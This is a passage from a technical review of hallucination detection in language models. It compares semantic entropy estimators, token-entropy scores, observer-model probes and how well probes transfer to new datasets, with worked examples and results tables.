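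In the clearest demonstration of text-only detection, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, and labelled 150 claims from these texts by hand. Another model turned each claim into questions, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The claim's score was the average semantic entropy over its questions, with the original claim counted among the answers. This score had a higher AUROC than either asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true or using a version of p(True) adapted to paragraphs. But if users discarded more than a fifth of the claims, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with p(True) than with semantic entropy.

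### How few samples miss possible answers

Ten answers often miss some of the meanings a model could produce. Suppose there are five meanings, the second 1/2 as likely as the first, the third 1/3 as likely, and so on. The chance that ten answers all miss a meaning with probability *p* is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The rarest meaning has a probability of about 0.09, so ten answers miss it about 40% of the time. Adding up the chances for all five gives 1.0, so on average ten answers miss one of the five meanings.

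McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, use this model to show why discrete semantic entropy is too low. The formula divides all the probability among the groups that appear in the sample and leaves none for groups that don't. They confirmed the effect on five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, using standard semantic entropy from 100 samples as the best available proxy for the true value.

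Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a small catch. Many species that appear only once suggest that many more remain unseen. The Good–Turing estimate turns this idea into a number called coverage:

$$C = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of answers and *f*₁ is the number of groups with a single answer. Ten answers in groups of 6, 3 and 1 have a coverage of 0.9. Dividing the three observed meanings by 0.9 gives an estimate of 3.3 meanings in all. A corrected entropy then uses the coverage twice:

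$$\hat{H} = -\sum_i \frac{C p_i \ln(C p_i)}{1-(1-C p_i)^n}$$

Multiplying each group's share *pᵢ* by *C* reserves some probability for unseen meanings. The denominator is the chance that a meaning with that probability appears at least once in *n* answers. Dividing by it gives rare groups extra weight to account for similar groups that the sample missed. For groups of 6, 3 and 1 answers, the estimated entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.06 nats.

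Good–Turing coverage is zero when all the answers differ, which makes the estimated number of meanings infinite. McCabe and colleagues therefore compute a second estimate, based on how strongly each pair of answers entail each other, and use the larger of the two. With ten samples, this hybrid reduced the mean squared error of the entropy by 31% to 64% in all 20 combinations of model and dataset.

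Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Unseen Mass*, developed a "soft-hybrid" estimator, SHADE, for even smaller samples. It starts from a different coverage formula, which also uses *f*₂, the number of groups with exactly two answers:

$$C = 1 - a f_1 - b f_2, \qquad a = \frac{1 - 2.08\,n^{-0.7}}{n}, \qquad b = 4.1\,n^{-1.7}$$

Five answers in groups of 3, 1 and 1 have a coverage of 0.87.

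The second quantity is a soft count of meanings. SHADE treats the answers as points in a network and weights each link by how strongly the answers entail each other. It then computes the network's eigenvalues, which are numbers that describe how it splits into clusters. Each fully separate cluster adds 1 to the count, and looser divisions add a fraction. Suppose the count for these five answers is 3.8.

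SHADE takes a weighted average of the two estimates when coverage is high, and uses a smooth version of the larger estimate when coverage is low. Coverage is high here, and the weighted average simplifies to the number of observed meanings plus (1 − *C*) times the soft count, which is 3 + 0.13 × 3.8 = 3.5. A small correction for sample size, (3 − 1)/(2 × 5) = 0.2, brings the total to 3.7 meanings. SHADE then applies the corrected entropy formula with 3/3.7 as the coverage, which gives 1.37 nats, compared with 0.95 without any correction.

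The coverage formula gives odd results with so few answers. Before the soft count is applied, five answers in groups of 2, 2 and 1 produce an estimate of 7.4 meanings, about the same as the estimate for five answers that all differ.

SHADE still counts meanings better than its rivals. With five samples, its average error against a count from 100 samples was 2.86 meanings, compared with 4.18 for simply counting the groups. Its advantage in detecting wrong answers is smaller and disappears with more samples, as these average AUROCs over four datasets show:

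| Method | 5 samples | 8 samples | 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE | 0.694 | 0.709 | 0.694 |
| Uncorrected entropy of the groups | 0.671 | 0.703 | 0.705 |
| Method labelled discrete semantic entropy | 0.639 | 0.616 | 0.649 |

The last two rows should be the same, because discrete semantic entropy is the uncorrected entropy of the groups, but Pan and colleagues do not explain why they differ. With five samples, SHADE leads one row by 0.055 and the other by 0.023, and the smaller figure is safer to rely on.

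A better estimate of entropy does not necessarily improve detection. A correction can raise the AUROC only if it changes how the questions rank by entropy, which is more likely with five sampled answers per question than with ten.

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) takes a Bayesian approach to the same problem. It computes a best estimate of the semantic entropy and a variance, while allowing for uncertainty about the number of meanings. A service could use the variance to stop sampling early on questions where a few answers are enough, and use the remaining samples on the others.

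### What the extra answers cost

Generating five to ten extra answers takes little compute when each is a few words long. It takes much more with reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. If one answer takes 10,000 tokens, ten more take 100,000. A service can generate them in parallel to limit the delay, but it still pays for all of them.

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, looked for a combination of signals that needed less compute. They tested three open reasoning models, including gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 17 tasks. Most questions were multiple-choice and the rest had numerical answers, so the answers needed no grouping by meaning. The two signals were agreement, which is the share of answers that match the most common one, and the confidence from 0 to 100 that the model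 output with its answer. The combined score is the average of the two, with confidence rescaled to between 0 and 1.

| Average AUROC | Confidence, 1 answer | Confidence, 8 answers | Agreement, 8 answers | Both, 2 answers | Both, 8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Other STEM subjects | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

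Combining agreement and stated confidence across two answers works better than using either signal alone across eight. One likely reason is that two answers can only agree or disagree, so agreement sorts the questions into two groups, and stated confidence then ranks the questions within each group. The method depends on how useful the model's stated confidence is, which varies by subject. On law questions, stated confidence from a single answer scored only 0.574.

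Asking a model about its own errors also works much worse on long text. When Obeso and colleagues asked two Llama models to identify their own hallucinations, the results were useful on short answers, but the AUROC on long responses was 0.58 to 0.68.

Sampling long text also takes a lot of computation because every claim needs its own questions and answers. If a response contains 20 claims and each leads to two questions with three answers each, checking it takes 120 extra answers. Comparing those answers takes further computation. Han, Band and colleagues, who built the claim-by-claim factuality probes, ran semantic entropy on only a fifth of their test claims because it required so much computation.

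### Uncertainty from a single answer

Log-probabilities offer a way to avoid extra answers altogether. The simplest measure is perplexity, which is high when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens it wrote:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(z_t \mid z_{<t}, x)\right)$$

Here *m* is the number of tokens in the answer and *zₜ* is the token at position *t*. A related measure averages the entropy of the next-token probabilities over all positions. A single doubtful token in a long, otherwise predictable sentence may barely change either average.

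Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, try to keep that information. Their Calibrated Entropy Score uses the entropy *hₜ* of the next-token probabilities at each position. They first collect these entropies from many correct answers, and let *F*(*z*) be the share of tokens whose entropy is at most *z*. For a new answer, they find the average entropy and the highest entropy, convert each into a share using *F*, and take the geometric mean:

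$$\mathrm{CES} = \sqrt{F(\bar{h}) \cdot F(h_{\max})}$$

Suppose the five tokens of an answer have entropies of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 1.6 and 0. The average is 0.4 and the maximum is 1.6. If 80% of the reference tokens have an entropy of 0.4 or less and 97% have an entropy of 1.6 or less, the score is √(0.80 × 0.97) = 0.88. An answer with an entropy of 0.4 at every token has the same average but scores 0.80.

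The reference set does not need labels. An unsupervised version uses all the collected answers, right and wrong, and performs about as well.

The score does not need the whole distribution over the vocabulary either. Villani and colleagues used every token's probability for the six open models, but only the 20 most probable tokens at each position for the four OpenAI models. Truncation lowers the highest possible entropy from 11.5 nats for a vocabulary of 100,000 to 3.0 for 20 tokens, so the reference set should use the same number of tokens per position as the answers being tested. The median AUROC was 0.669 on the OpenAI models and 0.642 on the open ones, which gives no sign that truncation makes the method fail, although the models differ in other ways too.

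The Calibrated Entropy Score improves very little on simpler measures. Across 80 combinations of model and dataset, its median AUROC was 0.653, compared with 0.652 for perplexity, which requires only the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Each combination used the same 500 answers as both reference set and test set. This overlap matters less for the unsupervised version, which doesn't use the labels.

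The comparison with sampling is more striking. These are average AUROCs over the eight datasets for two of the models:

| Method | Answers sampled | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated Entropy Score, unsupervised | none | 0.665 | 0.678 |
| Perplexity | none | 0.660 | 0.674 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.637 | 0.578 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 10 | 0.655 | 0.624 |
| Kernel language entropy | 10 | 0.675 | 0.640 |

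Kernel language entropy, a later refinement of semantic entropy, measures how similar sampled answers are in meaning instead of grouping them as the same or different. It improves on semantic entropy for both models, but on GPT-4o-mini even perplexity does better than any of the sampling methods.

These results are hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues measured. Newer models cannot fully explain the difference, because both studies include Llama-2-7B-Chat. For that model, semantic entropy averaged only 0.63 in the later study, on versions of the same five datasets. The later study put five example questions in each prompt and had a language model label the answers. The examples may have made the wording of the answers more uniform, which would leave less variation for grouping by meaning to correct. An AUROC from one study is a poor guide to how the same method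 will perform in another.

Villani and colleagues note that their single-answer score works less well on answers shorter than ten tokens, which include many factual answers, and that it cannot detect errors the model makes with confidence. Like naive entropy, token entropies also reflect uncertainty about wording as well as facts.

### Observer models

Someone who cannot read the hidden states of the model that wrote a text can still give the text to an open model, called an observer, and read the observer's hidden states.

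O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, used Gemma-2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters as observers. The observer reads a source passage followed by a sentence that may or may not agree with it. A linear probe on the hidden state at the final full stop then estimates whether the passage supports the sentence.

Two of the datasets contain news articles. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the test sentences, following instructions to either stick to the facts in the article or add an invented detail. A third dataset, ContraTales, contains short stories whose last sentence may contradict an earlier one, as when a bald character goes for a haircut.

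The probe's F1 scores were 0.99 and 0.97 on the news datasets and 0.75 on ContraTales. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of errors caught, and a perfect detector scores 1. The probe beat the strongest alternative on the news datasets by 0.05 to 0.08, and the alternatives on ContraTales by 0.09 to 0.27. Using the largest observer raised the ContraTales score to 0.84.

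But the alternatives were weak. They compared words, names, sentence similarity or attention patterns, and did not include semantic entropy or a capable model acting as judge. On ContraTales, the best alternative scored an F1 of 0.66 and the probe scored 0.75. If half the examples contain an error, a detector that flags everything scores 0.67, so the probe is a modest improvement on flagging everything.

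O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that the near-perfect news scores may also depend on how GPT-4.1-mini writes when told to invent something. Their results also suggest that the probe partly measures novelty. Text with the lowest hallucination scores was consistently repetitive, and pushing a model's hidden states in the "faithful" direction made it repeat itself in 84% of summaries. A sentence that repeats its source is usually faithful, but a good summary also needs new wording.

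Han, Band and colleagues also tested observers on factual claims without giving them a source passage. GPT-4o-mini split each long response into single claims and rewrote them as complete sentences. An observer read each claim, and a linear probe on the observer's hidden states estimated whether the claim was true. The table gives the AUROC for Llama observers of four sizes. The first two rows cover biographies labelled with the help of Wikipedia, and the last three cover older texts labelled by people.

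| Model that wrote the text | 3B observer | 8B observer | 70B observer | 405B observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.700 | 0.767 | 0.773 | 0.758 (itself) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.625 | 0.653 | 0.691 | 0.708 |
| InstructGPT | 0.692 | 0.732 | 0.701 | not tested |
| ChatGPT | 0.689 | 0.698 | 0.650 | not tested |
| PerplexityAI | 0.623 | 0.628 | 0.605 | not tested |

The best evidence for observers is in the first row, where Llama-3.1-405B's own hidden states were no more useful for judging its claims than those of much smaller models. This may be because even the 405B model reads the rewritten claim as new text, so the probe doesn't use the hidden states from when the model wrote the original. In both cases, the probe measures how true the claim looks to the model reading it.

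The other rows are less encouraging. Scores on GPT-4o-mini's text rise with the size of the observer, but on text from the three older systems, the 8B observer scores higher than the 70B one. Scores are lowest throughout on PerplexityAI's text, perhaps because it searches the web and includes facts that the observer never learned. The same problem could arise whenever the system that generated the text has access to much more information than the observer, and all the systems whose text was tested are now old.

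### Which errors each method can catch

An observer has no direct access to the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text. Suppose a model is uncertain whether sotorasib targets KRAS G12C or G12D and happens to write G12C, which is correct. Sampling more answers from the model would show that this was partly luck, but an observer sees only the correct answer. Neither study trained an observer to predict the writing model's semantic entropy, so it is unknown how much of that uncertainty an observer could infer from the question alone.

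This independence is also an advantage, because an observer can object to a claim that the writer would repeat every time. The methods therefore catch different errors:

| Error | Sampling | Token entropies of one answer | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented date that changes with each attempt | Yes, if the samples differ | Often, if the model is unsure at the date's tokens | Only if the date looks wrong to the observer |
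| A misconception that the model always repeats | No | No | Only if the observer has learned better |
| A summary that contradicts its source | Only if other samples differ | Only if the model was unsure | Often, if the observer also reads the source |

The observer is more likely to catch an error that comes from a gap in the writer's training than one that is common in the text both models learned from. Two models trained on much of the same web text may well have learned the same false claim about the Great Wall.

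## Which probes still work on unfamiliar questions

When Kossen and colleagues tested their probes on new datasets, semantic entropy probes beat correctness probes for every model, but all four datasets contain short factual questions. Later studies tested detectors on tasks less similar to those they were trained on, and many of the detectors did little better than guessing.

### Recognising the task instead of the error

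RAGTruth, one of the two collections in the *SEReDeEP* experiments, has models answer questions, write summaries and turn structured data into text. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, traced much of detectors' success on RAGTruth to this mix of tasks. Human annotators had found hallucinations in 86% of Llama-2-7B's data-to-text responses, but in only 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries. A "naive classifier" that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else can exploit this difference without using the content of the responses.

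Suppose each task has 100 responses. Of the 184 responses with hallucinations, 86 are data-to-text, so the rule catches 47%. Of the 116 sound responses, 14 are data-to-text, so the rule correctly passes 88%. The AUROC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of these two shares, here 0.67. On the real test set, the rule did slightly better and nearly matched the trained detectors:

| Detector | AUROC on RAGTruth, Llama-2-7B |
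|---|---|
| Naive classifier | 0.712 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.714 |
| SAPLMA, the correctness classifier of Azaria and Mitchell | 0.704 |
| ReDeEP, better version | 0.746 |

The data-to-text prompts contain JSON, a data format full of braces and quotation marks. A linear probe on the last token's hidden state distinguished these prompts from the others perfectly (AUROC 1.0), so any probe trained on the mixed data could also rely on recognizing the prompt type.

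Equal scores don't prove that the semantic entropy probe used the shortcut of recognizing the task. Scoring each task separately removes that shortcut, and ReDeEP's AUROC then fell from 0.73 on the mixture to 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data-to-text. An ordinary linear probe trained on hallucination labels scored 0.80 on the mixture and between 0.64 and 0.69 on the separate tasks, so it had found some signal beyond the task. The main results don't break down the semantic entropy probe's score by task. *SEReDeEP*'s accuracy on RAGTruth should also be checked on each task separately.

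### Scores after a change of dataset

Dubanowska and colleagues also trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD. The linear probe scored 0.51, a random forest 0.50 and SAPLMA 0.55. Even when trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another, the linear probe scored only 0.45 to 0.56. The best cross-task result was 0.65, for SAPLMA trained on summaries and tested on data-to-text.

ReDeEP involves tuning settings rather than training a classifier, but it had the same weakness. On Dolly, another collection of answers based on documents, it scored 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

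Dubanowska and colleagues conclude that detectors that use a model's internals cannot currently generalise to new data. Their main transfer tests support this for ReDeEP and for classifiers trained on hallucination labels, but include no semantic entropy probe. The tests are also unusually hard. RAGTruth's labels mark whether a response is faithful to a supplied text, so changing the dataset can change what counts as an error as well as the topic.

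Orgad, Toker and colleagues also found limited transfer in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025), which tested correctness probes on question answering and other tasks. The probes transferred mainly between tasks that need similar skills. Many of their scores on new datasets were above chance, but they rarely exceeded the scores from using the model's token probabilities alone. This suggests that the signal that transfers is largely the model's uncertainty about its output, and that the rest is specific to the task.

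The broadest comparison of the two training targets is in *OpenHalDet*, which covers 17 datasets and four models from 2024 and 2025. The table gives the average AUROC on its question-answering datasets. SAPLMA is again the probe trained on correctness labels, and semantic entropy uses five samples.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Semantic entropy probe | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.625 | 0.810 | 0.810 |
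| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.660 | 0.658 | 0.760 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.590 | 0.648 | 0.809 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.587 | 0.729 | 0.740 |

The benchmark has eight kinds of task, including summaries, mathematics, code and the use of software tools. SAPLMA beats the semantic entropy probe in 26 of the 32 combinations of task and model. But each detector was trained and tested on questions from the same dataset, so the comparison shows that correctness labels work better on familiar questions, but not whether they also do so on unfamiliar ones.

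Some of the semantic entropy probe's scores are puzzling. On mathematics problems with Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy scored 0.509, almost chance, while the probe trained to predict it scored 0.825. A probe can outscore a noisy target because training on many examples averages out the noise, but here the target had almost no relation to errors, so there was little signal to recover. The probe may have learned some other property of the problems that accompanies errors. If so, there is little reason to expect it to work on a different set of problems.

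### Models trained to predict their own accuracy

*LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudever, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on which signal transfers. The study trained ten open models, including Llama-2-7b-chat, phi-4 and Qwen3.5-9B, to predict how accurately they would answer multiple-choice questions. The questions came from MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), MedMCQA (medical exams) and arithmetic problems such as 48213 × 87.

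With multiple-choice questions, one forward pass gives the probability of every possible answer, so no sampling is necessary. Yax and colleagues define accuracy on a question as the probability that the model gives to the correct option. They define output consistency from the entropy *H* over the *M* options:

$$\mathrm{Con} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

Each option is a separate meaning, so consistency is semantic entropy rescaled and reversed. It ranges from 0, when the model picks at random, to 1, when it always picks the same option. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. The entropy is 0.17 nats out of a possible 1.39, and the consistency is 0.88. The accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct but 0.01 if it is wrong, so the two measures differ most on confident errors.

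To train each model, Yax and colleagues added LoRA matrices to its layers and a linear probe at the end. The probe read the hidden state after the question and options, before the model had answered, and learned to predict accuracy. None of the models was trained to predict consistency. They used about 90% of the questions for training and took the test questions from categories absent from the training data.

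Before training, the confidence that the models put into words had almost no relation to their accuracy, with an average correlation *r* of 0.04. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship.) The trained predictions reached 0.73 on the held-out categories. What the predictions followed depended on the questions, as these correlations for Qwen3.5-9B illustrate:

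| Test questions | With accuracy | With consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medical topics | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The held-out arithmetic category was multiplication by a single digit. The training data contained harder multiplications, as well as additions and subtractions of the same size, so the test problems were close to familiar ones. The held-out medical topics were ophthalmology, physiology and skin, which are much less like the rest of the exam. On many of these questions the model reliably chose the same wrong option, and the predicted accuracy was far too high. It never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although the true accuracy was often near zero.

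The ten models together follow the same pattern. This table subtracts the correlation with consistency from the correlation with accuracy, so a negative number means that the predictions followed consistency more closely:

| Trained on | Tested on | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | 0.23 ± 0.07 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA | −0.14 ± 0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | All datasets | −0.13 ± 0.02 |

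Yax and colleagues also measured the distance in meaning between each of 38,581 test questions and the 100 nearest training questions. The further away a question was, the more closely the prediction tracked consistency relative to accuracy. This fits the order in which the models learned, since they learned to predict consistency early in training. On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, they later learned to predict their accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly, but they had in effect memorised which questions they got right, and this did not carry over to the held-out topics.

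The consistency result could have a trivial explanation, since the last layer's output determines the logits, which determine consistency, and a probe there could simply copy it. Yax and colleagues therefore retrained every model with the probe halfway through the network. The predictions were less accurate overall, with the average correlation falling from 0.73 to 0.55, but on medical questions those for Qwen3.5-9B still correlated more with consistency (0.88) than with accuracy (0.76). On arithmetic, they no longer correlated more with accuracy (0.86) than with consistency (0.88). Usable information about the model's uncertainty is therefore present well before the last layer, as Kossen and colleagues hypothesised.

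These results support the view of Kossen and colleagues that entropy is the signal that transfers, but they are weaker evidence for training a probe on entropy. The models learned to follow consistency from accuracy labels alone, so training on consistency directly might have added little. The published correlations don't show whether it would have helped. If the predictions for medical questions correlate at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy, the correlation between consistency and accuracy could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.96. A perfect predictor of consistency might therefore have predicted accuracy much worse than the trained model did, or much better.

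The models in this experiment also had advantages over a linear probe. Fine-tuning changed their hidden states, while a linear probe must use them unchanged. The training sets held about 10,000 to 109,000 questions, compared with one or two thousand for a typical semantic entropy probe, and all the questions had the same multiple-choice layout. Correctness probes with fewer examples and a change of format may never learn the general signal, which would explain why they failed in the tests by Dubanowska and colleagues.

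### Yes-or-no questions

Probes trained on entropy labels can also learn a shortcut. Semantic entropy probes scored highly on BioASQ even in early layers, where the model has done little processing. Kossen and colleagues suggest this is because the dataset contains yes-or-no questions, whose low entropy is easy to detect.

A yes-or-no question normally has only two possible answers, so its semantic entropy cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the threshold for "high" entropy is 1 nat, every yes-or-no question is labeled "low", even if the model answers "yes" five times and "no" five times. The model will be wrong about half the time on such a question. A probe that has learned only that questions starting with "Is" or "Does" have low entropy would predict the label correctly but miss the error.

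This shortcut probably doesn't explain semantic entropy probes' lead when BioASQ was the new dataset. The other three datasets mostly ask for names, dates and short phrases, so probes trained on them had little chance to learn it. But subtler cues could transfer between all four datasets. For example, questions about obscure people tend to produce varied answers, and a probe could recognise an unusual name in any of the datasets.

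### An input-only baseline

A study of introspection in language models suggests a way to measure how much such cues contribute. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments in which models seemed able to report on their own hidden states. In one experiment, the original researchers computed a number from a model's hidden states for each sentence and split the sentences into two groups by that number. They then put some sentences with their group labels into the prompt and asked the model to label new ones. The model did better than chance, which looked like evidence that it had access to its own hidden states.

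Singh and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict labels derived from hidden states, using only the input embeddings (the fixed vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) averaged over each sentence. The classifiers matched or beat the predictions of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, so the labels were largely predictable from the words alone.

A second control used labels unrelated to the words' meaning. The original experiment defined some labels using a probe trained to recognise unethical actions. Singh and colleagues shuffled the training labels before fitting that probe, which made its direction in the hidden states arbitrary. The model's accuracy at predicting the new labels fell almost to the level it would reach by always choosing the more common label.

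Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in a study of how models weigh a fact they have learned against a false claim in the prompt. The task was to predict which of three classes each belief's strength fell into. Llama-3-70B and Gemma-3-27B had scored between 0.42 and 0.54. A classifier given only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored between 0.50 and 0.57. Singh and colleagues suspect that it detected how common the names are.

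None of these experiments tested hallucination probes. But semantic entropy labels also come from a model's own behaviour, and the wording of a question may predict them just as well. Every probe should therefore have an input-only baseline. This is the same kind of classifier, trained on the same labels and tested on the same new dataset, but it uses only the average of the input embeddings of the question's tokens. For a probe that reads the second-last token (SLT), the average should include the answer's tokens too.

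The averaging matters for a probe on the token before generating (TBG) because that token is always a colon in the prompts used by Kossen and colleagues. Its input embedding is therefore the same for every question, and a baseline that used only that embedding would score exactly 0.5. The probe would look impressive by comparison even if it detected only topics.

Suppose a probe scores 0.75 on a new dataset. If a baseline classifier that uses only the average of the input's embeddings scores 0.73, the model's processing has added very little. If the baseline scores 0.55, most of the probe's signal comes from something the model computed. Averaging embeddings ignores word order, so a second baseline should use the hidden states of an unrelated small model. Both baselines need to be much weaker than the model under test, because a model computes its hidden states from the input, and a powerful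 enough input-only classifier could reproduce them.

### Signals from the question and from the answer

Once the model has written an answer, a probe can use information from the answer's text as well as the question. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) separated these two sources of information in correctness probes for 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used four sets of factual questions, including TriviaQA and PopQA, which has many questions about little-known subjects.

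In their main experiment, Luo and colleagues block the flow of information from the question. For example, the question might be "What is the capital of South Carolina?" and the answer might name Columbia. They zero out the attention from later tokens to the question's key words in every layer up to the one the probe reads. If this changes how the probe classifies the answer, they call the case question-anchored. If not, they call it answer-anchored.

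Sorting cases by whether the probe's verdict changes guarantees some difference between the two groups, so the other tests are more informative. In one test, Luo and colleagues removed the question and had the model read only its answer. The probe's verdicts changed substantially for question-anchored cases but hardly at all for answer-anchored ones. In another, they replaced the question's key words with those of a different question, which changed far more verdicts in the question-anchored group than in the answer-anchored group.

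The models answered question-anchored cases correctly much more often than answer-anchored ones, and question-anchored cases tended to concern well-known subjects. Answer-anchored cases were more common for rare facts, where the model is most likely to confabulate. In answer-anchored cases, the probe's output depends mostly on how the answer reads without the question.

That may partly explain why probes transfer poorly. How an invented answer reads depends on its length, style and subject, which all change with the task. Luo and colleagues trained separate probes for the two groups and combined them, raising the AUROC for Llama-3-8B from 0.887 to 0.921 on PopQA and from 0.702 to 0.746 on Natural Questions. They did not report whether either probe transfers better to a new dataset. A TBG probe cannot use the answer-anchored signal because it runs before the model generates an answer.

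Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, tried to improve transfer by removing the question from the answer's hidden state. Their method, QAOD (Question-Answer Orthogonal Decomposition), takes the hidden state of the question's last token, *h*<sub>Q</sub>, and that of the answer's last token, *h*<sub>A</sub>. It subtracts the part of the answer's vector that points along the question's vector:

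$$v_\perp = h_A - \frac{h_A \cdot h_Q}{\lVert h_Q \rVert^2}\, h_Q$$

If *h*<sub>Q</sub> is (2, 0) and *h*<sub>A</sub> is (3, 4), the fraction is 6/4 = 1.5, and subtracting (3, 0) from *h*<sub>A</sub> leaves (0, 4). A small neural network, trained on correctness labels, then classifies what remains in selected layers.

Yao and colleagues trained detectors on TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions and tested them on BioASQ. The table compares their scores with those of detectors trained on BioASQ itself. The last column shows SINdex, a method related to semantic entropy that measures disagreement among ten sampled answers.

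| Model | SAPLMA, trained on BioASQ | SAPLMA, trained elsewhere | QAOD, trained on BioASQ | QAOD, trained elsewhere | SINdex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.757 | 0.592 | 0.746 | 0.722 | 0.729 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.792 | 0.568 | 0.775 | 0.756 | 0.792 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.817 | 0.553 | 0.784 | 0.767 | 0.805 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.832 | 0.636 | 0.800 | 0.775 | 0.814 |

SAPLMA's score drops by 0.17 to 0.26 when its training data comes from elsewhere, while QAOD's drops by no more than 0.03. QAOD achieves this large improvement with a single subtraction and a choice of layers, and its results show that correctness labels can produce a detector that transfers. It leads the best rival probe for each model by 11 to 19 points. The paper reports a lead of up to 21 points over the best rival, but that figure is the lead over SAPLMA. All the scores come from a single random seed.

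Sampling still does better than QAOD on BioASQ for all four models, which is more evidence that disagreement between answers is a reliable signal on new questions. The comparison did not include a semantic entropy probe, so we don't know whether one would keep that advantage with a single pass.

Yao and colleagues also trained classifiers on the other datasets and tested them on BioASQ. Classifiers that used only the question's hidden state did at least as well as those that used only the answer's, scoring 0.711 versus 0.661 for Qwen3-14B and 0.730 versus 0.724 for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

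The question's hidden state may reflect the model's uncertainty, which a TBG probe is supposed to detect, or only that the question is of a difficult type. A baseline that uses only the input embeddings would help distinguish these possibilities, because the embeddings contain the question's words but nothing the model has computed from them.

### Changing the direction a probe finds

If a probe's direction in the hidden states helps cause errors, moving the hidden states along it should change how often the model is wrong. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detection Without Correction* on seven models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They asked each model 500 TriviaQA questions and computed the difference between the average hidden states for right and wrong answers. They then added this difference to the hidden state at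 one layer, just before the first word of the answer, at six strengths from −3 to +3 standard deviations.

No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength. Roy and colleagues suggest that the direction may accompany errors without causing them, or that a change at one layer and one position may be too crude.

Another, simpler reason to expect few corrections is that shifting a model's hidden states can't make it recall a fact it never learned, such as a person's birthday. A probe could therefore detect real uncertainty along a direction that is useless for correcting errors. Still, it is odd that the shift corrected none of the roughly 180 questions Qwen2.5-7B got wrong. If it had often led to a different sensible answer, a few should have been right by luck. The shift may have barely changed the answers, or made them incoherent.

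Other interventions did have effects. O'Neill and colleagues altered hallucination rates by changing their observer's direction, and Han and colleagues changed the semantic uncertainty of a model's output by altering a few neurons. A change in the spread of answers is the better test for a semantic entropy probe, because the probe predicts that spread.

Roy and colleagues also compared their correctness probes with a simple confidence measure based on the answer's token probabilities. The simple measure scored higher for the five largest models, with 0.752 against the probe's 0.671 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.761 against 0.660 for Pythia-6.9B. As in the study by Orgad and colleagues, the probe added little to the information already in the model's output. Its remaining advantage is that it can run before the model answers.

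### An experiment to decide between the targets

No study has compared the two training targets on very different tasks while also checking what the question alone can predict. Such an experiment could use a recent open model and five tasks, such as trivia, medicine, law, arithmetic and code. Researchers would train both kinds of probe on the same hidden states from four of the tasks, test them on the fifth, and repeat this until each task had been left out once. They would choose the layers and regularisation separately for each kind of probe, using only the training tasks. They would also run an input-only baseline for each kind of label, a token-probability baseline and sampled semantic entropy. They would report AUROC separately for each task and for yes-or-no questions, so that no detector could raise its score just by telling one group from another.

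Adding a second model would make it much easier to tell whether a probe only recognises generally difficult questions. Both models would answer the same questions, and the test would include only those on which one model had high semantic entropy and the other low. A classifier that recognises generally difficult questions would give each question the same score for both models, but the two models would have opposite labels, so its AUROC, averaged over the two models, would be exactly 0.5. A probe that scored well above 0.5 would be responding to something particular to each model. An input-only baseline trained separately for each model would then show how much of the probe's performance could be explained by which topics each model is weak on.

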